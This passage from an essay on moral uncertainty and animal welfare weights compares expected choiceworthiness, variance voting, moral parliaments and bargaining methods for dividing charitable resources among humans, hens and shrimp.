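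The limit is only as firm as the judgment about Tim, and it is less convincing for desire theories. Tim might want his children to be safe more than he wants the torture to stop. If welfare depends on the strength of desires, knowing that they are safe could outweigh his pain. But a desire theory could also give more weight to the hen's welfare, since the hen may want to get out of its cage as much as it can want anything. The choice of theory matters even more for AI. Fischer thinks we cannot yet estimate welfare ranges for AI systems under hedonism, because we have no reason to think any of their states are the same as states in living things. Fischer thinks we might be able to estimate them under other theories of welfare.

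Rethink Priorities accepts that anyone who rejects equal status should discount its estimates further, though it thinks hierarchical views are very hard to defend. The table applies all these adjustments to one shrimp, including an invented status multiplier of 0.1, the kind of multiplier Kagan's theory would require.

| Step | Starting from the mean range | Starting from neurophysiology alone |
|---|---|---|
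| Welfare range if sentient | 0.2 | 0.00088 |
| Multiply by a 40% chance of sentience | 0.08 | 0.00035 |
| Divide by 3 for an objective-list theory | 0.027 | 0.00012 |
| Multiply by 0.1 for lower status | 0.0027 | 0.000012 |

Here the two ethical adjustments together reduce a shrimp's weight by a factor of 30, much less than the choice of model does. For a chicken, the adjustments matter more than the choice of model, because the two models differ only by a factor of about 12. With a multiplier of 0.001, the adjustments would matter more for shrimp too.

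These adjustments mainly affect how animals compare with people. If all four kinds of animal in the funding exercise lack the additional goods on the objective list, their ranges shrink by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if they all have the same lower status. But a hierarchy could give shrimp a lower status than chickens. On the mean ranges, the figure is 300 million for shrimp and 23 million for chickens, so chickens would rank above shrimp if a shrimp had less than about a thirteenth of a chicken's status.

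### Theories that reject the total

For some theories, the problem is the use of totals rather than the size of the multiplier. Scanlon's contractualism does not add up harms to different individuals, and Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies this restriction to decisions about donations. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. In this view, individuals have stronger claims to help the more they can expect to gain from it, so someone who will probably die without help has a very strong claim.

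If the contract also covered animals, a welfare range could help show how strong a hen's claim was. But the claims of the 1.5 billion shrimp in the exercise could not be added together, so the person at risk of malaria would come first. Rethink Priorities describes a less strict version on which numbers matter when claims are similarly serious. A large enough group facing permanent paraplegia could outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with paper cuts could. On this version, a small change in a shrimp's estimated range might decide whether shrimp count in the comparison at all.

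Carruthers would give a shrimp no weight, however much it could feel. Korsgaard rejects any neutral ranking of animals against people. She could accept that a hen feels pain a third as intensely as a human, but not that the hen therefore matters a third as much. Under Regan's theory, moral weights cannot justify a harmful experiment. The theory offers less guidance to a donor who funds work to help chickens but not shrimp, because the donor harms neither.

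### Should humans or animals be the unit?

Even someone who accepts adding up welfare across individuals has to choose a unit before averaging over uncertain moral weights, and that choice can reverse which option comes out better. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains this with an example by Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering. In it, you can help either one human or two elephants, each by the same amount, and you think an elephant is equally likely to count as much as a human or a quarter as much.

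If the human's worth is set at 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, which favors helping the elephants. If the two elephants' combined worth is instead set at 1, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2. That average is also 1.25, but it favors helping the human.

The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Whatever amount is in yours, the other seems equally likely to contain half or double that, which would make it worth 1.25 times as much on average. So it seems you should swap, but you could then use the same argument to justify swapping back.

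The effect is larger when the possible weights are further apart. As an invented example, suppose a hen is equally likely to count for a tenth or a thousandth as much as a human.

| Fixed unit | Value of the other being | Average | Hens that equal one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | A hen is worth 0.1 or 0.001 | 0.0505 | About 20 |
| Hen = 1 | A human is worth 10 or 1,000 | 505 | 505 |

A charity that could help either one person or 100 hens would choose the hens if it averaged the two views' estimates with the human as the unit, but the person if it used the hen as the unit. The first average depends mostly on the view that gives hens more weight, and the second on the view that gives them less. If there is any chance that hens do not count at all, a human is worth infinitely many hens under the second method.

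Shiller and Michael St Jules think the human should be the unit. We know from our own experience how bad pain feels, and learning more about chickens doesn't change that. Because we don't know how a hen's pain compares, the hen's value should vary while ours stays fixed. Shiller adds that this works because the project assumes hedonism throughout, so the only uncertainty is about facts. Comparing units across ethical theories is harder.

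A commenter called titotal objects that an alien could reason the same way. Suppose an astronaut can save either a human or an alien, and moral weight depends on the number of neurons. The astronaut thinks there is a 50% chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. On average, the alien is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025 humans. An alien with the same uncertainty about humans would conclude that a human is worth about three aliens. Their situations are symmetrical, so titotal thinks both must be making a mistake.

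Lukas Finnveden adds that fixing human experience as the unit can lead to guaranteed losses. Someone who had forgotten what pain and pleasure were like would have no reason to favour either the human or the alien, so they might pay a penny to switch their help to the human. As they could have predicted from the start, once they had felt pain again, they would take their own experience as the unit and pay two pennies to switch their help back to the alien.

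Shiller admits that the alien case is odd, but replies that the human and the alien have different evidence because each knows only its own experience. In reply to Finnveden, St Jules says that real people never start from the position of the person who has forgotten. He also points out that a hen, unlike the alien, does not hold the opposite view. Titotal responds that a sound method for chickens should also work for aliens.

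Shiller's answer is convincing when the odds come from evidence about an animal's brain and behaviour, as they partly do for hens, but less so when they only express ignorance, as they do for the alien and largely for shrimp. Shiller discusses a further doubt from Tomasik and Carl Shulman, who suggest that the facts may not determine which states count as suffering, so that deciding what to call suffering is partly an ethical choice. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens. If it is true of insects, knowing exactly how bad our own pain feels would not settle how to compare it with theirs.

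## How high-stakes theories prevail in expected choiceworthiness

Someone unsure whether Singer or Carruthers is right cannot simply use human experience as the unit, as Shiller does, because the two theories may share no unit. A prominent proposal is to find a common unit where possible and maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the theory's reasons for choosing it. To find the option's expected choiceworthiness, or EC, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results:

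EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is our credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. MEC recommends the option with the highest total.

Suppose a donor can fund a project that helps hens or one that helps people. On an inclusive theory, the hen project scores 100 and the human project 10. On a human-only theory, the hen project scores 0 and the human project still scores 10. If the donor's credence in the inclusive theory is p, the hen project's expected choiceworthiness is 100p and the human project's is 10. The projects tie when p is 10%. At 11%, the donor should fund the hen project, despite being 89% confident that hens do not count. If the hen project helped ten times as many hens and scored 1,000 on the inclusive theory, any credence above 1% would be enough.

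### Doubts about facts and doubts about morality

MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, for which averaging is the standard method. They imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she should not eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She also doesn't know why she is unsure. She may be missing a fact about what chickens can experience, or she may not know which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

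One objection is that moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a theory is true. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

Their best argument for counting stakes as well as probabilities is the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

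| Option | Charlotte counts for nothing | Charlotte counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both theories but plainly the sensible choice. Under MEC, it is the best option as long as Susan's credence that Charlotte has full value is between about 2% and 96%.

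Cases like this make it hard to deny that stakes matter, but they do not show that we can always compare stakes. MacAskill and Ord apply MEC only to theories whose scores we can put on a shared scale. In Susan's case the scale is easy to find, because both theories add up welfare and differ only over whose welfare to include.

### Where the common scale comes from

A theory could rank every option, including gambles, without setting a unit of value. If getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B's value is halfway between theirs. Judgments like this fix the relative sizes of the gaps between options, but they would still hold if we multiplied every score by ten.

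But the donor's decision would change. In the next table, the human-only scores stay at 0 and 10, while the inclusive theory's scores rise or fall together.

| Hen project on the inclusive theory | Human project on the inclusive theory | Credence in the inclusive theory at which the projects tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 92% |

Someone certain of the inclusive theory would act the same way in every row. The rows differ only in how that theory is compared with the other one, and this changes the threshold from about 1% to about 92%.

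For some pairs of theories, one row seems more natural than the others. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) considers two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. They agree about humans, so saving a human life should score the same on both. That makes the second row the natural choice, because the human project scores 10 there whichever theory is true.

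But two theories can often agree in more than one place. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who at first thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient, then decides that the two are equally valuable. He might have concluded that animals are rational too, which raises the value of their welfare, or that rationality adds nothing, which lowers the value of human welfare.

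They use a choice between a chicken dinner and a vegetarian one to show how much this matters. On a simplified version of ordinary morality, a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. The invented scores below combine the diner's pleasure with the harm to the animal.

| Meal | Ordinary morality | Equality, by raising animals | Equality, by lowering humans |
|---|---|---|---|
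| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If the alternative to ordinary morality is the version of equality that raises the value of animals, a diner following MEC should avoid chicken at any credence in equality above about 0.9%. If it is the version that lowers the value of humans, the threshold is about 98.9%. If the diner divides their credence between the two versions, the one with higher stakes will usually determine the choice, since even 2% credence in it would outweigh 90% in ordinary morality. MacAskill and colleagues find this reply plausible up to a point, but they worry about letting a very small credence determine so much.

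Most people who change their minds about hens seem to be raising the moral weight they give animals. They come to think that a hen's pain matters in the way they always thought human pain did, and human pain seems no less bad to them than before. But someone would be lowering the weight they give humans if they gave up Kagan's hierarchy because they could no longer see why being able to enjoy art should make a toothache matter more.

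It is harder to find a part that Singer's and Kant's theories share. Kant's objection to using a person merely as a means is not a quantity of welfare, so no obvious number of suffering hens would equal it. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons may still be possible, because choiceworthiness could be a quantity that different theories assign to the same acts, much as two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object. That would make the comparison meaningful, but physicists can weigh the object, and we have no similar way to measure where Kant's theory belongs on the scale.

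### Giving each theory an equal say

When two theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend "variance voting". This method stretches or shrinks each theory's scores until every theory has the same variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. No theory then gains influence just because someone wrote its scores in larger numbers. We then weight the rescaled scores by our credence in each theory and choose the option with the highest average.

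In the donor's case, the inclusive scores of 100 and 10 have an average of 55, and each lies 45 away from it. Dividing these distances by 45 gives the hen project +1 and the human project −1. The human-only scores of 0 and 10 lie 5 away from their average, so the same procedure gives the hen project −1 and the human project +1. With a 90% credence in the human-only theory, the totals are:

- hen project: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8
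- human project: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.8

The human project wins easily. It would win by the same margin if the hen project had scored 1,000 or a million, because with only two options the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1. The method therefore picks the option favored by whichever theory has more than half of the donor's credence.

The donor's credences and the theories' rankings have not changed, and the theories never agreed about which project to fund. The hen project won at 11% credence because of the common scale, and it loses once we remove that scale.

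Variance voting also has an odd feature, which is that adding an option nobody wants to take can change which of the others wins. Suppose the donor can also do nothing, which scores 0 on both theories. This third option changes the spreads, and the hen project now needs a credence of about 51% in the inclusive theory to beat the human project. A donor with a credence of 50.5% would therefore switch from hens to people. MacAskill and colleagues know this and tentatively accept it, because avoiding it would mean measuring the spread over every conceivable option, and nobody could carry out that calculation.

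They would not use variance voting for two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about animals. In their example, a world of 100 humans scores 100 on both versions, and adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 on the version that counts animals. If we shrank that version's scores so that both had the same range, the 100 humans would be worth only 20. Someone who came to believe that animals count would then have to believe that humans matter a fifth as much as before. Equalising the variance would have a similar effect.

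A donor's threshold can therefore depend on why they doubt that hens count. If the doubt comes from a utilitarianism that counts only human pleasure, a credence just above 10% in the inclusive theory is enough to favor the hens. If it comes from Carruthers's theory, and that theory has no common scale with Singer's, the donor needs a credence above 50% in Singer's.

Susan's decision is much less sensitive. If we equalise the variance of her two theories, splitting the vial is still clearly the best option at even credences, because half a vial each is nearly the best option on both theories. A donor dividing money between hens and people usually has no such compromise. If each dollar does as much good as the last, an even split scores halfway between the two projects on both theories, so under MEC it can never beat the better project.

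### Why inclusion is rarely free

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid comparing stakes. Dan Moller, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, observed that no view seems to forbid avoiding meat, so all the moral risk lies in eating it. If that were right, vegetarianism would be robust because it is safe on every view, and defending it would not require a common scale for comparing stakes across theories.

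In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) objects that philosophers have drawn such conclusions too simply, partly because there are various defensible ways to compare theories. He adds that moral issues interact, so a choice that looks safe when we consider one question may be risky when we consider several.

A choice is entirely safe only under unusual conditions. MacAskill and Ord describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She should choose the risotto if she has any credence in the view that animals matter. But if she preferred the foie gras, she would have a self-interested reason to order it and would have to weigh her pleasure against the moral risk.

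There can also be moral reasons against restricting one's diet. On the total view behind the replaceability argument, it could be wrong to refuse beef or lamb from good farms. A restricted diet might also cost money that could have saved a life. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that giving about $3,200 to an effective charity does as much good as saving a life. Spending an extra $1.53 a week on food would add up to that amount over forty years.

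Replaceability is a serious difficulty for a general argument for vegetarianism. MacAskill and colleagues still accept that the argument from uncertainty is "basically right" about factory-farmed chicken, though it requires the judgment that those chickens' lives are not worth living. The point about cost matters only to people who would give away what they saved. Many vegetarians spend less on food than they used to, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone who bought the cheapest food available would never spend more than a vegetarian.

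Donors and governments have a much harder time avoiding the cost of including more beings, because they cannot spend the same money on both better barns and malaria nets.

### Swamping

A theory swamps its rivals when its stakes are so large that it decides the outcome despite a low credence. The inclusive theory does this when the hen project scores 1,000 under it and wins with only 2% credence in the theory. Many philosophers see such results as a sign of a problem with MEC or with the common scale.

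MacAskill and colleagues think swamping is often what we should expect. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility, however unlikely, would have dominated any sensible decision about the test. Nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. Similarly, they think that if a moral theory implies that a great deal is at stake, we should represent it that way.

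This is a good reply to anyone who finds swamping absurd in itself, but the two cases differ. Everyone agreed on how bad destroying the planet would be, so the physicists only had to work out the probability. In the donor's case, the stakes themselves depend on the theory whose truth is in doubt. When we use averages to decide about money or health, we normally use our own view of how good each result would be. MEC instead uses the values each theory assigns, including theories we think are probably false, so a theory can gain influence just by assigning higher stakes.

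Swamping doesn't reliably help animals either. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only people who already exist with one that also counts everyone who might exist. They estimate that even a one in ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species would mean at least 10 trillion future people on average. That is more than a thousand times the number alive when they wrote, about 7 billion, so the second theory could decide almost any choice that affects the distant future. A donor who funds work to help hens because there are so many of them may have to switch to a project that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. The future might also contain vast numbers of animals, but then the donor should try to help those animals instead of today's hens.

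MEC also fits badly with the common belief that donors may choose freely between good causes. In MEC's simplest form, a theory permits an option only if no other option scores higher. A theory that permits both of the donor's projects must therefore give them the same score, say 10 each. If the donor has 99% credence in that theory and 1% in the inclusive one, the hen project averages 9.9 + 1 = 10.9 and the human project averages 9.9 + 0.1 = 10. MEC then requires the donor to choose the hen project, despite their 99% credence in a theory that permits either.

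A defender can answer that this is harmless, since the more probable theory gives no reason against the hens. That answer works for a tie between charities, but less well if the probable theory permits people to spend money on themselves even when giving it away would do more good. Such a theory does not treat the two options as equally good, and a single score for each cannot represent the permission. MacAskill and Ord discuss the related complaint that MEC asks too much of people. They answer that anyone who finds a moral theory too demanding should already have lowered their credence in it, so counting the complaint against MEC as well would count it twice. This is a fair reply about sacrifice, but it does not explain how to represent a permission.

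### Infinite stakes

The problem is worse if a theory contains absolute prohibitions. Suppose a researcher has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on harmful animal experiments, like the one in Regan's theory, and a 99% credence in a theory that allows an experiment likely to save many children. If breaking the ban is infinitely wrong, the experiment's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, because 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite. Philosophers call a rule "fanatical" when tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can determine its verdicts.

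The researcher could accept the verdict and cancel the experiment, but should presumably also give some tiny credence to a theory on which letting the children die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so MEC cannot rank them. MacAskill and colleagues, whose example is a lie that would save lives, conclude that the problem makes MEC unworkable, not just counterintuitive. They also reject the suggestion that we should have no credence in absolute prohibitions, since Kant and other serious philosophers seem to have believed in them.

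Their main answer is that decisions under factual uncertainty face the same difficulty. For example, there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral theories too.

The standard solution, which is to limit how good or bad anything can be, may not carry over so easily to moral theories. A limit may be reasonable when it describes how much one person cares about ever larger prizes. But on many moral theories, the millionth suffering hen matters as much as the first, and a limit would replace such a theory with a different one. MacAskill and colleagues say that limits have severe problems. They also cannot switch to variance voting just because the stakes look too large, because they reserve it for theories that have no common scale.

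They have a better answer for absolute prohibitions. A theory can rank every forbidden act below every permitted one without implying that the forbidden acts are infinitely worse, or worse by any particular amount. We could then score its options by their position in the ranking, so that the theory would count without automatically overriding the others. This would keep the researcher from being paralyzed, but it doesn't help with a theory whose stakes are enormous but finite.

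### Ignoring the less likely theories

A simple way to keep improbable theories from determining a decision is to ignore them. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, people act on whichever theory they find most probable. A donor with 90% credence in the human-only theory would fund the human project, no matter how many hens the alternative could help.

This rule's verdicts depend on how we count theories. A donor might have 40% credence in Singer's theory and 60% in the view that we owe animals nothing directly, which makes the second view the favourite. But if the donor splits that 60% equally among the theories of Kant, Carruthers and Gauthier, each gets 20%, and Singer's theory becomes the favourite although the donor is no more confident in it than before.

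Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose to treat two theories as one if we are certain that they will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and Ord reply that almost any theory comes in many slightly different versions, so a person's favourite might have a credence of only 2%. That theory would then prevail over 98 similar theories with 1% each, even if all 98 condemned what it recommended.

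We could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This handles the 98 theories correctly, and with two options it gives the same results as variance voting. But someone who follows this rule can make a series of swaps that each look like an improvement and end up with a worse version of the option they started with. The rule also ignores stakes. If an act is slightly better on a theory with 51% of our credence and gravely wrong on one with 49%, this rule and My Favourite Theory both recommend it.

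My Favourite Theory treats animals of doubtful sentience particularly strangely. Two people might each be 60% confident that shrimp do not matter. One accepts Singer's theory but doubts that shrimp can feel anything. The other is sure that shrimp can suffer but doubts that any animal counts morally. The first person's favourite theory includes every being that can suffer, so they must take seriously the 40% chance that shrimp can, and the number of shrimp may determine what they should do. The second person can ignore shrimp. Like Sophie, both would have to know the source of their doubt before they knew what to do.

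### Two kinds of caution about shrimp

Risk aversion can also limit the influence of unlikely possibilities. MacAskill and Ord would accept a risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if it were the right one for factual uncertainty. They mention a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from the worst result an option could have and gives less than full weight to the chances of doing better. In a simple version, we square those chances.

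Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that shrimp can suffer and that their suffering counts. If so, a shrimp project does 200 units of good; if not, it does none. A human project does 10 units either way. The shrimp project does more good on average, since 0.1 × 200 = 20. But a risk-averse donor who squares the 10% chance would score the shrimp project at only 0.01 × 200 = 2, and so would choose the human project.

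The result reverses if the donor is cautious about how the world turns out rather than about how much good the donation does. If shrimp can suffer, the world already contains a lot of suffering, which we can represent as −1,000.

| Project | State of the world if shrimp count (10%) | If they do not (90%) | Ordinary average | Risk-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | −800 | 0 | −80 | −800 + 0.81 × 800 = −152 |
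| Human | −990 | 10 | −90 | −990 + 0.81 × 1,000 = −180 |

On this second calculation, the risk-averse donor should help the shrimp, and by a wider margin than on the ordinary average. A cautious donor should therefore help people if they fear wasting the money, but shrimp if they fear leaving the worst possible world as it is. Someone who cares about shrimp for their own sake has more reason to use the second calculation, because it makes no difference to a shrimp whether a particular donor's money had an effect.

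### A small chance of a grave wrong

Anyone who wants to set unlikely theories aside has to explain why we may take the risk that they are true. MacAskill and colleagues compare eating meat with speeding. A driver who speeds down a street will probably hit nobody, but we still think she should slow down, because she would lose only a little time and someone might be crossing. Similarly, a diner who is fairly sure that animals do not matter would lose only some pleasure by avoiding meat, but eating it would be a grave wrong if she is mistaken.

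The comparison is persuasive when including more beings requires little sacrifice. It supports buying different eggs and Sebo's case for taking unlikely theories into account. It gives much less support to taking money from malaria nets to improve hen barns, because children may die for the sake of hens that don't matter morally if the human-only theory is true. That donor is more like an ambulance driver, who may cause a death by slowing down as well as by speeding.

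## Moral parliaments and bargaining over resources for animals

A donor who follows MEC will usually give everything to one project. Many donors would rather divide the money. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a version of this approach called Proportionality, which says that someone with 10% credence in a theory should spend 10% of their resources as that theory recommends. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, seem to divide their giving this way.

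Proportionality is one of several methods that treat moral uncertainty as a disagreement between people. We imagine that each theory has representatives, who decide what to do by voting, spending separately or bargaining. How much animals receive depends heavily on which procedure the representatives use.

### Voting on Kira's dinner

In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to our credence in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in detail. In the paper's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

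| View | Delegates | Meals it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and other vertebrates counts | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts, including clams | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory would give Kira the pie. Under approval voting, delegates can vote for as many options as they like. If they approve every meal their view permits, linguine gets 50 votes, the pie 40 and the curry 30.

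Newberry and Ord prefer "proportional chances voting". The delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. Ten delegates out of 100 would then seem to control a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, so even a large majority has a reason to offer them something. In an ordinary majority vote, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. In fact, the meal with the most votes wins, so an unlucky draw can't make Kira act on a very unlikely view. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

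Newberry and Ord think this parliament would probably choose the curry, because none of the delegates strongly object to it. That is doubtful if dinner is the only decision. The 40 human-welfare delegates like the curry least. The 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates also prefer linguine, since on their view clams hardly matter and Kira would enjoy the linguine more. Only the ten delegates who care about clams have a reason to insist on the curry, and they have little to offer the others except votes on other questions. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, so Kira might spare the clams if her parliament were also deciding something that mattered less to those ten delegates.

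So it matters how much a parliament decides at once. If it takes one question at a time, it can miss trades and end up with a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. But nobody can work out what it would decide if it settled every choice of a lifetime together. Votes can also form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a serious defect, but they think that stopping improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating decisions almost requires some inconsistency of this kind.

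### Giving each theory its own budget

Kaczmarek and colleagues model the decision on a marketplace instead of a parliament. Each theory's representative receives a share of the money equal to our credence in that theory, and can spend it or make deals with the other representatives.

In the earlier example, a hen project scores 100 on the inclusive theory and 0 on the human-only theory, while a human project scores 10 on both. If the donor has $100,000 and 10% credence in the inclusive theory, the inclusive representative spends $10,000 on hens and the human-only representative spends $90,000 on people. Moving money from people to hens would be worse on the human-only theory, and moving it back would be worse on the inclusive theory. Since no trade can help both representatives, the hens get 10% of the money.

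The next table compares this with MEC and with approval voting, assuming that delegates approve any project that does some good on their theory. All delegates then approve the human project, but only the inclusive ones approve the hen project.

| Credence in the inclusive theory | Hens' share under MEC | Under approval voting | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | Any share, because the projects tie | 0% | 10% |
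| 11% | 100% | 0% | 11% |

Credences are rarely precise enough to distinguish 9% from 11%, so the marketplace has the advantage that such a small difference hardly matters. But the marketplace would still give the hen project 10% if it helped ten times as many hens, and it seems wrong that learning this should make no difference to the donor. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that, over a series of choices, it seems appropriate to give a theory priority in the choices where it has most at stake. That helps the hens only if the donor has other decisions in which the inclusive representative can concede.

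The marketplace also allows for moral permissions, which MEC has trouble representing. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on bed nets that would save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits either, but has some sympathy for Singer's view that he must give the money away. In the marketplace, Singer's representative has nothing to offer the common-sense representative, who can keep most of the savings for the car. This result is closer to what most people believe about charity. But if the common-sense theory is indifferent between the car and the nets, its representative is refusing to help Singer's even though it would lose nothing by doing so.

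### Trades that help both sides

Separate spending can be wasteful. In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is bad to create anyone. One representative funds fertility treatment and the other funds contraception, so the effects cancel out, although both would have preferred to spend the whole sum on bed nets.

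To decide which deal the representatives would make, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let *d* be the "disagreement point", which is what happens if there is no deal. In the marketplace, each representative then spends their own share. For any possible deal *a*, we work out how much better it is than *d* on each theory and multiply the two gains:

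(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

Here CW₁ and CW₂ are the choiceworthiness scores under the two theories. The representatives choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Multiplying favours deals that benefit both sides about equally. For example, gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 2 and 6 give 12.

Suppose our donor finds a third project, which gives hens more space and so slows the spread of bird flu to people. It scores 60 on the inclusive theory and 9.5 on the human-only theory. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

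| Use of the money | Score on the inclusive theory | Score on the human-only theory | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 10% to hens, 90% to people | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Half to the shared project, half to people | 35 | 9.75 | 16 × 0.75 = 12 |
| Everything to the shared project | 60 | 9.5 | 41 × 0.5 = 20.5 |

No other division of the money has a higher product than the last row, so the whole budget goes to a project that helps hens, even though the donor has 90% credence in a theory on which hens do not count. The calculation does not need a common scale, because multiplying every inclusive score by ten would make every product ten times larger and leave the best deal unchanged. Unlike under MEC, a theory cannot outweigh the others just because its scores are large.

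The good outcome for the hens depended on such a project existing. The human-only representative can score 9 without a deal, so they will reject any project less than 90% as good for people as the human project. If the donor's credence in the inclusive theory were 40%, the representative could score only 6 without a deal and might accept a project a little over 60% as good for people.

Compromise is easier between theories that both give animals moral standing. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone equally torn between Singer's and Kagan's theories has enough bricks to block one shaft, which would save the animals in it but drown those in the other. Singer's theory favours saving the canaries, and Kagan's, if it gives canaries a low enough status, favours saving the giraffes. Splitting the bricks between the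 shafts would kill all the animals. Leaving both shafts alone would save six giraffes and twelve canaries, which both theories rank second best and prefer to tossing a coin over which shaft to block. Sensible representatives of the two theories would agree to leave both alone. They could not reach a similar compromise with a representative of Carruthers's theory, which gives no reason to save either species for its own sake.

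### What the Moral Parliament Tool recommends

In 2024, Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets donors fill a parliament with delegates and try different ways of reaching a decision. The delegates represent worldviews, which combine an ethical theory with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has settings for which beings matter, whether future individuals count, and how valuable pleasure, flourishing and justice are. The tool uses these settings to score 19 hypothetical charitable projects.

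When every worldview has the same number of delegates, MEC gives nearly the whole budget to shrimp, because the worldviews that favour the shrimp project do so by a huge margin. With the same delegates holding the same views, approval voting leans towards global health, since all the worldviews place some value on relieving human suffering and several place little or no value on helping shrimp. If each worldview instead spends its own share of the budget, the money goes to a mixture of human and animal projects.

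Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, as a moral parliament. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% identified most with utilitarianism and only 3.5% with deontology. MEC divided this parliament's budget between shrimp and AI safety. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp, while approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money over many projects. The choice of method therefore makes a large difference even in a group where most people accept some form of the same theory.

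The results also depend on how the tool represents each theory. In its settings for Kantianism, humans have full weight and animals have none, and justice matters but pleasure and pain do not. These settings are assumptions, and they match Kant's view much better than Korsgaard's.

Users can change the settings, so a donor could add a Korsgaardian delegate that gives weight to animals. The delegate would also have to give weight to pain, or a project that only made hens more comfortable would still score badly. Korsgaard also refuses to rank humans above animals or to add up benefits across individuals, which would be harder to express as a list of weights.

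The new delegate's influence would depend on the method. Suppose a donor has 20% credence in Kantianism, divided equally between Kant's version and Korsgaard's. In the marketplace, Korsgaard's representatives would control 10% of the budget and might spend some of it on people. Under approval voting, a good animal project could gain up to 10% of the votes, which would matter only in a close contest. Under MEC, adding Korsgaard's delegate might make almost no difference, because shrimp could already be getting nearly the whole budget.

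### A fund that averages the methods

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a similar model to divide pooled donations among funds that work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks such as pandemics. Rethink Priorities reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

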